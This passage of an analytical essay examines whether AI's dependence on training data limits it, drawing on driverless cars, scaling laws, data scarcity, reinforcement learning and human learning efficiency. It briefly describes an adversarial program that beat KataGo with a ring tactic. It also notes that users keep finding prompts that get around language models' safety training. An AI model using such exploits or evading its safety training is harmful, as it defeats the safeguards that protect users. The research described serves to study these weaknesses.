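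Driverless cars are the longest real-world test of this problem. They are not language models, but they also learn much of what they do from data, and they have to work on streets nobody controls. By 2015, several companies had announced that they would mass-produce driverless cars before 2020, but they did not. Liu and Feng's *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) traces much of the delay to the rarity of dangerous moments, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road unexpectedly.

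At each training step, the program computes a change to the network's weights from every example in a batch, then averages these changes. Liu and Feng consider the case where ordinary driving adds only noise to the average. If dangerous moments make up a share 10⁻ʳ of the data, the variance of the average is at least 10ʳ times what it would be if the program ignored the changes computed from ordinary driving. At one dangerous moment per million examples, a network would need about a million times as much data to get an equally precise average. Existing methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand. The problem also gets worse as cars become safer, because they get into fewer dangerous situations from which they could learn.

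The theorem assumes that ordinary examples affect the weights as strongly as dangerous ones do, which Liu and Feng expect mainly early in training. It suggests training only on the dangerous moments, though they warn that these are hard to identify. They also suggest developing models that generalize better from little data and cars that get into fewer dangerous situations.

People learn to drive with little data, about 50 hours of instruction according to *Epicycles All The Way Down*. By 2019, Waymo, the driverless taxi company that began as a Google project, had driven 20 million real miles and 10 billion simulated ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a learner has already spent many years watching how people and objects move, and new drivers crash far more often than experienced ones, but the gap is still very large.

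Liu and Feng also wrote that measuring how safe a driverless car is would take hundreds of millions of miles, which they considered impractical. Waymo has now driven that far, reporting 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, or about 350 of the driving lifetimes described above. Its cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes with serious injuries, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had. The service is also no longer a small trial. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September alone.

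The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, did its own analysis of crashes from 2021 to 2024, excluding duplicate reports and incidents too minor for a person to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles, and that their injury crash rate was 81% lower. The difference was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the data covered few miles, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. The study itself, *Rise of the machines*, found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

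These comparisons have limits. The human average includes drunk and drowsy drivers. Waymo's benchmarks leave out freeways, and its five areas get no appreciable snow. Deaths are also too rare to compare with confidence. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance.

The cars had a good deal of help reaching this level, some of it from simulation, which can supply events that are too rare on real roads. University of Michigan Engineering (2023) reported that virtual traffic trained to create dangerous situations could make safety tests thousands of times faster. University of Michigan Engineering (2026) described a follow-up that added near misses to the simulated crashes and improved a test vehicle's safety performance by 90%.

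Simulation can also cover events that a company's cars have never encountered. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a huge, varied collection of videos. Engineers can request a tornado, an elephant or a flooded cul-de-sac in plain words, and the simulator generates what the car's cameras and lidar would detect. A situation can therefore be unlike anything a fleet has recorded but similar to something that someone has filmed. This weakens premise 3, which is about any data collected. But engineers must think of an event before they can request it, and a simulated elephant may not behave like a real one.

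Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, reduces the need to recognize objects, since a car can steer around a sofa on the road without identifying it. Maps reduce surprises. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have criticized Waymo's safety record because it comes entirely from city roads that the company had mapped beforehand.

The cars can also ask people for help. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote agents are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars. The agents answer the cars' questions but don't steer, and the cars can reject their advice. Seventy agents provide about 706,000 minutes a week, and the cars give over 400,000 rides a week, so the agents can spend at most 1.8 minutes on the average ride. That rules out constant supervision, but it would allow several ten-second answers per ride.

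How often self-driving cars request help from remote agents is unknown. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, says that Waymo and six other companies all refused to disclose it. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after a remote agent gave the car wrong information.

Supporters of premise 3 can say that Waymo succeeded partly by limiting where and in what conditions its cars drive. No car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, and rare events delayed the industry for years. A car can also usually pull over when it can't handle a situation, which a surgeon can't do in the middle of an operation. But the argument requires that rare situations cause machines to fail more often than people, and the crash figures are evidence of the opposite on the roads where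 Waymo operates.

### Rules that change over time

Sometimes the past misleads. Suppose a baker wants to know how many loaves customers will ask for tomorrow. Daily demand varies around a typical level by about 10 loaves, and the typical level itself drifts by about one loaf a day. Averaging the last *n* days gives an estimate whose squared error is roughly

100/*n* + *n*/3.

The first term is the daily noise, which shrinks as the baker averages over more days. The second is the drift, which grows as the records get older. Averaging over about 17 days works best, with a typical error of about 3 loaves, compared with about 11 loaves for a whole year. An ideal forecaster would give older days less weight, so the old records would do no harm, but they would barely help. This counts against trying to deal with premise 3 by collecting data once and for all.

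People can sometimes adapt to a new rule without seeing examples of it. On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. People managed because the government had told them about the change, so they could alter one rule and keep nearly everything else they knew about driving. A network trained only on recordings of earlier Swedish traffic would have kept left. A language model can at least read the announcement, and premise 5 covers whether it can apply one new sentence that contradicts a great many old examples. When nobody announces the change, people get it wrong at first too, like the reader of old film reviews who meets new slang.

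### Opponents who adapt

Some games have a strategy that no opponent can exploit. A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each option at random a third of the time needs no data and will break even on average against anyone, including an opponent who has studied all the player's past games. Go also has an unbeatable strategy in theory, but the game is far too large for anyone to calculate it, so even the strongest programs may have weaknesses for an opponent to find.

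In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human. They froze its weights and trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, although it was trained with less than 14% as much computing power. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by letting it build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounding the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, learned the tactic and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

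KataGo had become superhuman by playing millions of games against itself, but had evidently not learned from them to judge such rings correctly. This fits premise 2. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested a version of KataGo with the missing positions added to its training. It could resist the original attack, but a newly trained attacker beat it 91% of the time. New attackers also won 81% of games against a version trained in alternating rounds with an attacker, and 78% against a version that used a transformer as its network. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, so the defences worked against particular versions of the ring attack but not against the attack in general.

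A competent human player who has lost a ring once will probably watch for rings of any shape. But the contest was harder on KataGo than it would be on a person, because the attacker could practise as much as it liked on an opponent that never learned from a loss. Nobody has run that kind of search against a person. People have exploitable weaknesses too, and swindlers have used some of the same confidence tricks for centuries. But unlike the frozen program, people can change after being caught out. The Go results therefore support premise 5 as well as premise 2, at least for systems whose weights stay fixed during play.

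Language models have a similar problem, since users keep finding new prompts that get around their safety training. A weakness that only a determined attacker can find may not matter much in ordinary office work, but it would matter a great deal in a system that approves loans or protects a computer network, because more people would have a reason to look for it.

### Possibilities nobody could have listed

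In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk and uncertainty. An insurer who covers thousands of houses against fire faces risk, because past fires show what share of houses will burn. A manufacturer deciding whether to launch an unfamiliar product faces uncertainty, because there are too few similar cases to calculate the odds. Knight thought business profit was largely the reward for bearing uncertainty, since anyone can insure against a known risk. *Epicycles All The Way Down* cites a similar warning from the writer Nassim Taleb against the "ludic fallacy", which is treating real life as if it had known odds, like a casino game.

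In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how a rational person could act without known odds. If someone's choices satisfy certain rules of consistency, they will choose as if they had given every possible state of the world a probability and every outcome a value. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The table shows the results of each choice, with values in brackets added here for illustration.

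| Choice | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette (6) | No omelette (0) |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, saucer to wash (5.5) | Five-egg omelette, saucer to wash (4.5) |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette (5) | Five-egg omelette (5) |

If *p* is the cook's probability that the egg is rotten, the bowl is worth 6 − 6*p* on average, the saucer 5.5 − *p*, and the bin 5. The cook should therefore use the bowl if *p* is below 10%, the saucer if it is between 10% and 50%, and the bin if it is higher.

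The method requires a complete table. Savage called a situation simplified in this way a "small world" and thought it ridiculous to suppose anyone could draw up such a table for a whole life. He admitted that he had no rule for choosing a good small world and believed it might take judgment and experience. Adding a column for "something else" doesn't solve the problem, because the cook wouldn't know what to write in it.

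In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue that living things can deal with what is missing from the table and that no algorithm can. They base this on affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that a situation presents to a creature with goals. An engine block belongs in a car, but people can also use it as a tractor chassis or a paperweight, store wine bottles in its cylinders, or crack coconuts on its corners. They say that nobody can list all the uses in advance, because new ones appear as people's goals and tools change, though they don't claim that the number of uses is infinite. People also can't deduce one use from another, since the fact that an object works as a paperweight doesn't imply that it can crack coconuts.

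Roli and colleagues also argue that an algorithm can only draw conclusions from the categories its designers gave it. They compare this to building with Lego bricks. The number of possible models is enormous, but every one follows from the shapes of the bricks. If the builder also has sticky tape and a knife, there is no longer a fixed set of parts or ways to join them. People improvise like this when they plug a leaking ceiling with a cork, a waxed rag and some duct tape. Roli and colleagues conclude that no program running on an ordinary computer can achieve general intelligence. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of complex systems.

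They apply the same reasoning to robots, using the example of one that has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving around at random, the robot might bump into the block and detect that it is hard and sharp. But it could not tell that this discovery is useful and that moving the block to the left is not. If the solution takes several such steps, the robot gets no sign of progress until the coconut breaks, so it depends on luck.

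One weakness of the argument is that it assumes that if nobody can list the uses, no algorithm can find them. Nobody can list every sensible English sentence in advance either, yet programs produce new ones all the time. A language model can at least describe any use that a person can put into words, so the important question is whether it can pick out the good ones.

Another difficulty is that human improvisation may itself be recombination plus trial and error. Roli and colleagues grant that a program could discover that an engine block can crack coconuts if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. They say this wouldn't count as a new use, because it was implicit in what the program already knew. But people who crack a coconut on an engine block for the first time know these things too, so it is hard to see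 why combining them would be a discovery for a person but not for a machine.

Roli and colleagues would answer that a person notices the hardness because the person wants something, while nothing matters to an algorithm. They argue that organisms want things because they continually build and repair themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) repeats the argument that living systems can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves. Roli and colleagues also reply that the designers of deep learning systems still choose the data and the measure of success.

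This may be right about where goals come from, but the robot in their example already has its goal. It only has to work out what is relevant to opening a coconut, and language models have learned a lot about what people find relevant. In 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, although the best human ideas were as good or better. Some of the chatbots' ideas may have come straight from their training data, and nobody had to make them work with real objects. Even so, the result casts some doubt on the claim that algorithms can't find uses their designers never specified. A machine that opened coconuts on request would also satisfy the economic definition of general intelligence, whether or not it had goals of its own.

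Trial and error can go further than recombining what one already knows, because testing something in the world shows whether it works. Evolution has produced eyes and wings without understanding either. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) argues that every intelligent agent faces an uncertain future, and that organisms deal with it by producing many different solutions and keeping those that work. An economy also copes with uncertainty partly by letting many manufacturers try. Roughly half of new American businesses close within five years, so Knight's manufacturers evidently have no reliable way of foreseeing which products will succeed.

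Computers can also use trial and error, but Roli and colleagues say it has had disappointing results in simulated evolution. In Avida, a well-known simulation, digital organisms compete and reproduce, and some become parasites. The researchers say such simulations always stall at some level of complexity, because the organisms can exploit only what the programmers made exploitable. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) raises a partly similar concern. It cites an argument that the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning leaves out Knight's kind of uncertainty, and says that a system also needs an open-ended search for novelty, which can produce new goals as well as new solutions.

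Unlike Avida's organisms, a robot in a real kitchen is not confined to a world that someone programmed, and neither is a software agent that can run experiments and read the results. The agents that learned to generate Brainfuck programs from Python did so without anyone suggesting it, although Roli and colleagues could say that both languages are closed formal systems. The more practical difference between people and machines may be how quickly they learn. A person with a coconut might need two or three attempts, while a robot that starts from random movements might need many thousands. If so, the main obstacle is how little a machine learns from each attempt, which better methods might improve, rather than the impossibility of listing every use in advance.

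## How fast data requirements grow

Suppose a surveyor describes houses by 20 features, such as floor area, age and distance from a station, and sorts each feature into ten bands, which gives 10²⁰ possible descriptions. Ten trillion recorded sales, far more than have ever taken place, would cover at most one description in ten million. If premise 4 only meant that nobody can collect an example of every case, it would be true even for a problem this small.

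Suppose that each value of a feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount from the price, regardless of the other features. The rule then consists of 20 lists of ten amounts, or 200 numbers. Only 181 of these are independent, because raising every amount in one list and lowering every amount in another by the same sum leaves all prices unchanged. A surveyor who knew that the rule had this form could work it out from 181 well-chosen sales if prices followed it exactly, and perhaps from a few thousand if they were noisy. With 40 features instead of 20, the number of cases would rise to 10⁴⁰, but the rule would need only 400 numbers.

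Many real rules lie between these extremes. A garden may be worth more in a city, so pairs of features matter as well as single ones. The 190 pairs have 100 combinations each, so the rule needs 19,000 numbers to cover them. If features interact in threes, it needs about 1.1 million. The count reaches 10²⁰ only if all 20 features interact at once.

How fast data requirements grow depends on both the structure of the world and the learner's inductive bias. A program that stores past sales and looks for an exact match would need 10²⁰ examples even if each feature contributed separately to the price. If prices followed no pattern, nobody could predict the price of an unseen description. The no-free-lunch theorems formalize this point.

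Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, measured this dependence with artificial data built a little like language. Each category could appear as any of several pairs of large parts, each large part as any of several pairs of smaller ones, and so on down to a string of symbols. Networks had to identify the category from the string alone. Those with two layers needed examples in proportion to the number of possible strings, so their requirement grew exponentially with string length. With ten categories, ten symbols, ten interchangeable versions of each part and three levels, there are 100 million possible strings of eight symbols, but deeper networks would need only about 10,000 examples, according to the formula that fitted their results. A fourth level would raise the number of possible strings to 10¹⁶ and the deeper networks' requirement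 to 100,000.

The deep networks avoided exponential growth in data requirements by learning which groups of symbols were interchangeable, so that they could treat ten different pairs as one. When the researchers trained deep networks in a way that left their internal features almost unchanged, the exponential growth came back. The artificial data had a structure that suits deep networks, and the real world may not have it. But anyone who argues that data requirements must grow exponentially has to explain why the real world lacks such structure.

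### The long tail

A defender of premise 4 can drop the requirement of full coverage and ask instead how often a learner will meet a situation it has never seen. One model ranks situations from most to least common and gives the *r*-th a probability of *c r*⁻ᵃ, where *a* is greater than 1 and *c* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Word frequencies roughly follow such a law, named after the linguist George Zipf.

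After *n* examples, a situation has probably turned up if its probability is well above 1/*n*, and probably hasn't if it is well below. The dividing line falls at rank R = (*cn*)^(1/*a*). The chance that the next situation is new is therefore about the total probability of everything beyond that rank:

Σ *c r*⁻ᵃ (for *r* > R) ≈ *c* R^(1−*a*) / (*a* − 1), which is proportional to *n*^−(1 − 1/*a*).

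Cutting the share of new cases that are unfamiliar tenfold takes 10^(*a*/(*a* − 1)) times the data, which is 1,000 times for *a* = 1.5 and about 10¹¹ times for *a* = 1.1. With *a* = 1.5, roughly 1% of new cases are still unfamiliar after a million examples, and 0.1% after a billion. With *a* = 1.1, about 9% are after a trillion.

In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) derived this law for a deliberately simple learner that stores every example and answers correctly only on items it has already seen. He also showed that the result depends heavily on the tail. If there were only *m* situations, all equally common, the unseen share would shrink like e^(−*n*/*m*), falling below 0.01% at an average of ten examples per situation.

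The law should hold for unrelated facts, such as strangers' birthdays. It may fail when learning one thing helps with another. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, again used the layered strings of symbols but made some parts much rarer than others. When networks had to name a string's category, their error eventually fell at the rate Hutter's formula gives, because one unfamiliar part could make the whole answer wrong. When transformers had to predict the next symbol, as language models do, the differences in rarity affected only the details of the learning curve, and the layered structure determined its overall slope.

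### Rare concepts in pictures and text

The strongest measurements in favour of premise 4 come from models that handle pictures. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied 34 of them in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*. Ten were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and 24 generated images from text. Their training data came from five public collections, the largest of which had about 400 million captioned images. Such models often do well on "zero-shot" tests, for which they get no special training. The researchers wanted to know whether the things in those tests were really absent from the training data.

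They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 tests, including objects, kinds of scene and activities such as brushing teeth. For each concept, they searched the captions for its name and used an image-tagging program to look for it in the pictures. They then counted the examples in which both searches found it.

Accuracy rose in a straight line as the frequency *f* of a concept grew exponentially, so that approximately

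accuracy = A + B log₁₀ *f*.

If going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept adds ten points, the next ten points require 9,000 more examples, and the ten after that another 90,000. The pattern held for recognizing images, for finding the right caption or picture, and for the quality of generated images. It also held when the researchers removed the 50 million examples most similar to the tests from a training set of 200 million, and in models trained entirely on artificial images and captions.

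More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. Collecting more data of the same kind would not easily fix this, because a concept that was rare in one collection was usually rare in the others too. Udandarao and colleagues then built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Across 40 versions of CLIP, accuracy on this test was up to 20 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, a standard test of everyday categories. The most capable models had started to close the gap, with each extra point on ImageNet accompanied by about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts.

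The study measured how accuracy on one concept depends on the number of examples of that concept, so "exponential" here does not mean that data requirements grow exponentially with the number of concepts. Some rare concepts are probably also harder to recognize, since telling a wormsnake from other small brown snakes is more difficult than telling a dog from a car. A person who had never heard the name "tropical kingbird" would also fail to name the bird, because nobody can work out the name from general principles, but they might need to see only one labelled picture to learn it.

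Language models show much the same pattern when they recall facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took quiz questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and his birthplace, Florence. The open model BLOOM-176B answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and over 55% when there were 10,000, a gain of roughly ten points for each tenfold increase. To check that the documents caused the difference, the researchers deleted the relevant ones for a sample of questions and retrained a smaller model. Its accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had originally had many relevant documents.

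They estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion parameters (another word for weights) to do well on the rarest questions from memory. But the model's accuracy improved when a search program gave it a relevant document, and people who could read the background text were most accurate on the rarest questions. Facts are the most favourable case for premise 4, since a model has to get them from somewhere, but a model that can look them up doesn't need to memorize them.

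The number of examples a model needs also depends on its size. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites a finding that models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would hold about 250 gigabytes. *Neurograf v1* (2026) compares five Romanian and English models of different sizes, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens. Accuracy on one quiz rose by about 19.6 percentage points with a tenfold increase in size. The larger models learned more from the same text, though five models are too few to establish a law.

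Unlike these studies, Raventós and colleagues' experiment tested rules in the way the surveyor's problem does, and their networks needed only a tiny fraction of the possible price lists.

### What scaling laws predict

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted the first influential scaling laws for transformers. When data were the limiting factor, the loss L after training on D tokens followed

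L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095.

Halving the loss therefore takes 2^(1/0.095), or about 1,500, times the data.

Two years later, DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) separated the loss into three parts. After the model that came out of the work, people call this the Chinchilla law:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The next term is the error from having only N parameters, and the last is the error from having only D tokens. DeepMind's published value for β was 0.28, so halving the last term takes about 12 times the data.

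*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from DeepMind's graphs and found that DeepMind's formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published numbers less accurate. The new fit gives an exponent of 0.366, and *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found a similar 0.353 on a different collection of web text.

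In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) explained where such exponents might come from. The statistical link between two words weakens with distance, roughly as distance^−β (a different β from Chinchilla's). In a small data set, chance coincidences hide the weaker links. With more data, the model can detect them and use words from further back. If the remaining uncertainty about the next word falls as distance^−γ, the loss should approach its floor as D^(−γ/(2β)). The researchers measured both quantities in two collections of text and correctly predicted how the loss of small transformers would fall. The exponents were 0.185 for simple children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles.

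The following table converts these exponents into data.

| Source of the exponent | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.095 | 1,500 times | 34 billion times |
| Wikipedia articles (Cagnetta and colleagues) | 0.141 | 140 times | 12 million times |
| Children's stories (Cagnetta and colleagues) | 0.185 | 42 times | 250,000 times |
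| Chinchilla, as published | 0.28 | 12 times | 3,700 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 7 times | 690 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.366 | 7 times | 540 times |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no term for unpredictability, so "error" in the top row means the entire loss, including the part that no predictor could remove. In the other rows it means only the avoidable part. Every row describes a power law, so each halving of the error multiplies the data required by a fixed factor. These requirements grow quickly, but far more slowly than a table of cases, which grows exponentially.

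Improving a model takes more computing power as well as more data. A formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), based on the published Chinchilla numbers, implies that halving the whole avoidable loss takes about 90 times the computing power when developers increase model size and data together. The Chinchilla study recommends increasing the two at about the same rate, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice holds up well. The Chinchilla projections suggest that a model with 67 billion parameters should train on 1.5 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion.

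A power law can arise even when data are not scarce. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) derives one from Zipf's law in a toy model limited only by how many numbers it can use to represent each word.

### The case for a wall

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue that the exponents are too small for language models ever to become reliable enough for science. They compare the models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity by random sampling and has an exponent of 0.5. At that exponent, one more digit of accuracy takes 100 times the computing power, which scientists already find difficult. For language models, Coveney and Succi round Kaplan and colleagues' exponents up to 0.1 and conclude that a tenfold cut in error would take ten billion times the resources. With the exponent for computing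 power alone, 0.05, it would take 10²⁰ times the computing power.

The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the loss as a rate of mistakes. A model with a loss of 1.85 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among six equally likely next tokens. At a tenth of that loss, it would be nearly certain of each token. Nobody could predict ordinary text that well, but a student can get every answer right in a physics exam without being able to predict the wording of the textbook.

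Coveney and Succi partly concede this. They call the loss a "pseudo-metric", note that pushing it too low can make answers worse, and say that small errors in predicting the next word often don't matter. They also limit their argument to ordinary language models, excluding those trained to reason at length. Even in their account, the wall comes from the resources required, since adding more still brings some improvement.

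The newer formulas weaken the case further. On Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, a shortage of data adds only about 0.02 to the loss of a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with a floor of 1.82. This estimate is rough, because the runs behind the formula used at most 500 billion tokens, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Chinchilla's predictions get worse the further they are extrapolated. But if the estimate is even approximately right, more text can reduce the average loss only slightly.

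Supporters of premise 4 can fairly reply that an average can hide rare failures. If a model's loss is five points too high on one token in 10,000, the average rises by only 0.0005. Similarly, the taxi network almost always found the shortest route, even though its map of Manhattan had impossible streets. Both a low loss and a slowly falling one are therefore weak evidence about whether a model can handle rare situations.

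Reliability can also improve without any change in the model's loss. For example, repeated calls to one model, with a vote on each move, solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi.

### How much text is left

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate leaves out low-quality pages and allows for training on the same text more than once. They expected developers to use up this stock between 2026 and 2032.

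Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as its predecessor. The central estimate of the stock of public text is eight times that amount. Under Besiroglu and colleagues' exponent, using all of this text would reduce the data-limited error to a little under half. Under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, it would reduce the loss by about 18%. Public text can therefore support roughly one more increase of the size that developers used to make every few years. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 10 trillion parameters would use most of this text. Premise 4 is close to correct on this point.

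Companies also hold private text, and there is a great deal of video, but these would not supply the missing recordings of psychotherapy and closed-door negotiations. More web pages would not replace those recordings either. Kandpal and colleagues found that five large text collections, assembled in different ways, covered the same facts in very similar proportions.

Developers can train better models on the text they already have. In 2025, Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how best to train on 200 million tokens with unlimited computing power. They went through the text many times, used much stronger safeguards against memorization, and combined the predictions of several large models. They estimated that their best recipe matched ordinary training on about five times as much data. They tested it only at a small scale, but their fitted curves suggest that the advantage would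 persist with more data.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Models can also write their own training text, called synthetic data. The simplest kind rewords existing documents. In 2025, Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, compared two ways of teaching a model facts from the same source. A model trained on the original text ten times answered 24% of a set of factual questions correctly, while one trained once on each of ten rewordings answered 29%. The rewordings contained no new facts, so the second model had learned more from the same information.

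A model trained only on its own output can get worse. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text from the one before, and found that unusual material disappeared first. This is a serious problem for using synthetic data to supply rare cases. Other researchers soon found that the decline largely stops if the original human text stays in the training data, but this preserves only the rare cases that text already contained.

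Synthetic data can add something new when an outside check separates the good examples from the bad. A model can propose thousands of programs and keep those that pass their tests, or propose proofs and keep those that a proof checker accepts. Reinforcement learning relies on the same kind of check, and the amount of human text no longer limits it. But it still needs tasks and a reliable checker, which doesn't exist for fields such as psychotherapy.

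Reinforcement learning also gets very little information from each attempt. A mark of "pass" or "fail" carries at most one bit, and only if the model passes half the time. If the model passes once in a thousand attempts, the average falls to about 0.01 bits. On a hard problem, the model may generate 10,000 tokens or more before it gets this mark, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction after every token. Toby Ord made this argument in 2025, alongside his calculation about the million data centres.

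The early gains were much cheaper. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put the cost of turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 at about $294,000, compared with nearly $6 million for V3 itself. Such gains can also come from very few problems. In 2025, Yiping Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained a small Qwen model on a single mathematics problem, and its score on a standard test rose from 36% to 74%. The model can hardly have learned that much mathematics from one problem. In further experiments, related Qwen models improved even when the rewards were random, so the training probably brought out abilities the models already had.

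This makes it hard to forecast how much training reinforcement learning will need. If it mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining, it should need few attempts at first, but progress should then be limited by what the pretraining text contained. If it teaches new skills, it can improve models beyond that limit, but each skill may need an enormous number of attempts. The proofs and programs models produced in 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning can achieve a lot in fields where answers are easy to check.

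### Machines and people as learners

The usual example of slow machine learning is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated a large collection of human games, because the game was too complex to learn from nothing, and then played against versions of itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. In 2019 it reached the level of the best 0.2% of ranked players. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 would have 23 years of practice, so AlphaStar had more than 2,500 times as much. More realistically, a professional has perhaps 20,000 hours of play, or a little over two years, which raises the ratio to about 26,000.

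The gap looks larger still for language. On most estimates, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many. But Qwen3 also covers 119 languages and dialects, several programming languages and much of what people have written about law and medicine, none of which a 13-year-old is likely to know. Since 2023, the BabyLM competition has asked researchers to train models on at most 100 million words. Its tests mainly cover grammar and language understanding, and in the first year the best entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words. Those entries lacked a teenager's general knowledge and common sense, so a large gap remains, but the gap in learning to form sentences is smaller than 270,000 times.

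Words are only part of what a child takes in. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent about 10¹⁴ bytes to the brain, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. Much of this visual data is repetitive, since a child may look at the same kitchen for hours. Children who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason well, so vision cannot explain the whole difference between children and models.

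Children also get a head start from evolution. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. That is far too little to hold the experience of all our ancestors, but it may be enough to encode a good inductive bias. Defenders of language models sometimes count evolution's hundreds of millions of years as part of human learning. This may explain why people learn faster, but it doesn't help a robot that needs 10,000 attempts to open a coconut.

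Adults bring earlier learning to a new task too. A new StarCraft player already knows what soldiers, walls and ambushes are, and can ask a friend for advice. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this knowledge matters by redrawing a simple video game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked like anything familiar. People finished the original in a minute or two but needed about 20 minutes for the most heavily disguised version. They were still much faster than the learning programs of the day, whose performance barely changed between versions.

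Machines have also become better at learning from little experience. *Discussion on LLMs*, an appendix to an online AI safety textbook, gives the example of EfficientZero, a program from 2021 that passed median human performance on a set of 26 Atari games after two hours of play in each. DeepMind's 2015 Atari program needed about 38 days of play per game. EfficientZero learned a model of each game and practised inside it, which took more computing power but less play. It is not a language model, and Atari games are simple. But the play required fell several hundredfold in six years, so the gap between machines and people is unlikely to be a fixed property of neural networks.

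How much the remaining gap matters depends on how easily a program can get practice. AlphaStar fitted its 60,000 years of play into a few weeks by playing thousands of games at once, and DeepMind could then copy the result as often as it liked, whereas every human player has to learn from scratch. By Chollet's definition, needing so much experience still counts against the program. By the economic definition, it is only an expense if someone can simulate the task or record enough examples of it. No one can do either for a closed-door negotiation, so a machine would have to learn it from about as few examples as a person does, helped by whatever it had already learned elsewhere.

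## Attempted proofs that learning from data cannot succeed

Measurements can show that reaching a goal would take a lot of data, but not that it is impossible. Some critics have therefore looked for a mathematical proof of impossibility, which would hold regardless of what future models could do.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In 1996, David Wolpert published the best-known no-free-lunch theorems for machine learning. They imply that if all possible worlds count equally, no learner does better than any other on cases it has not seen.

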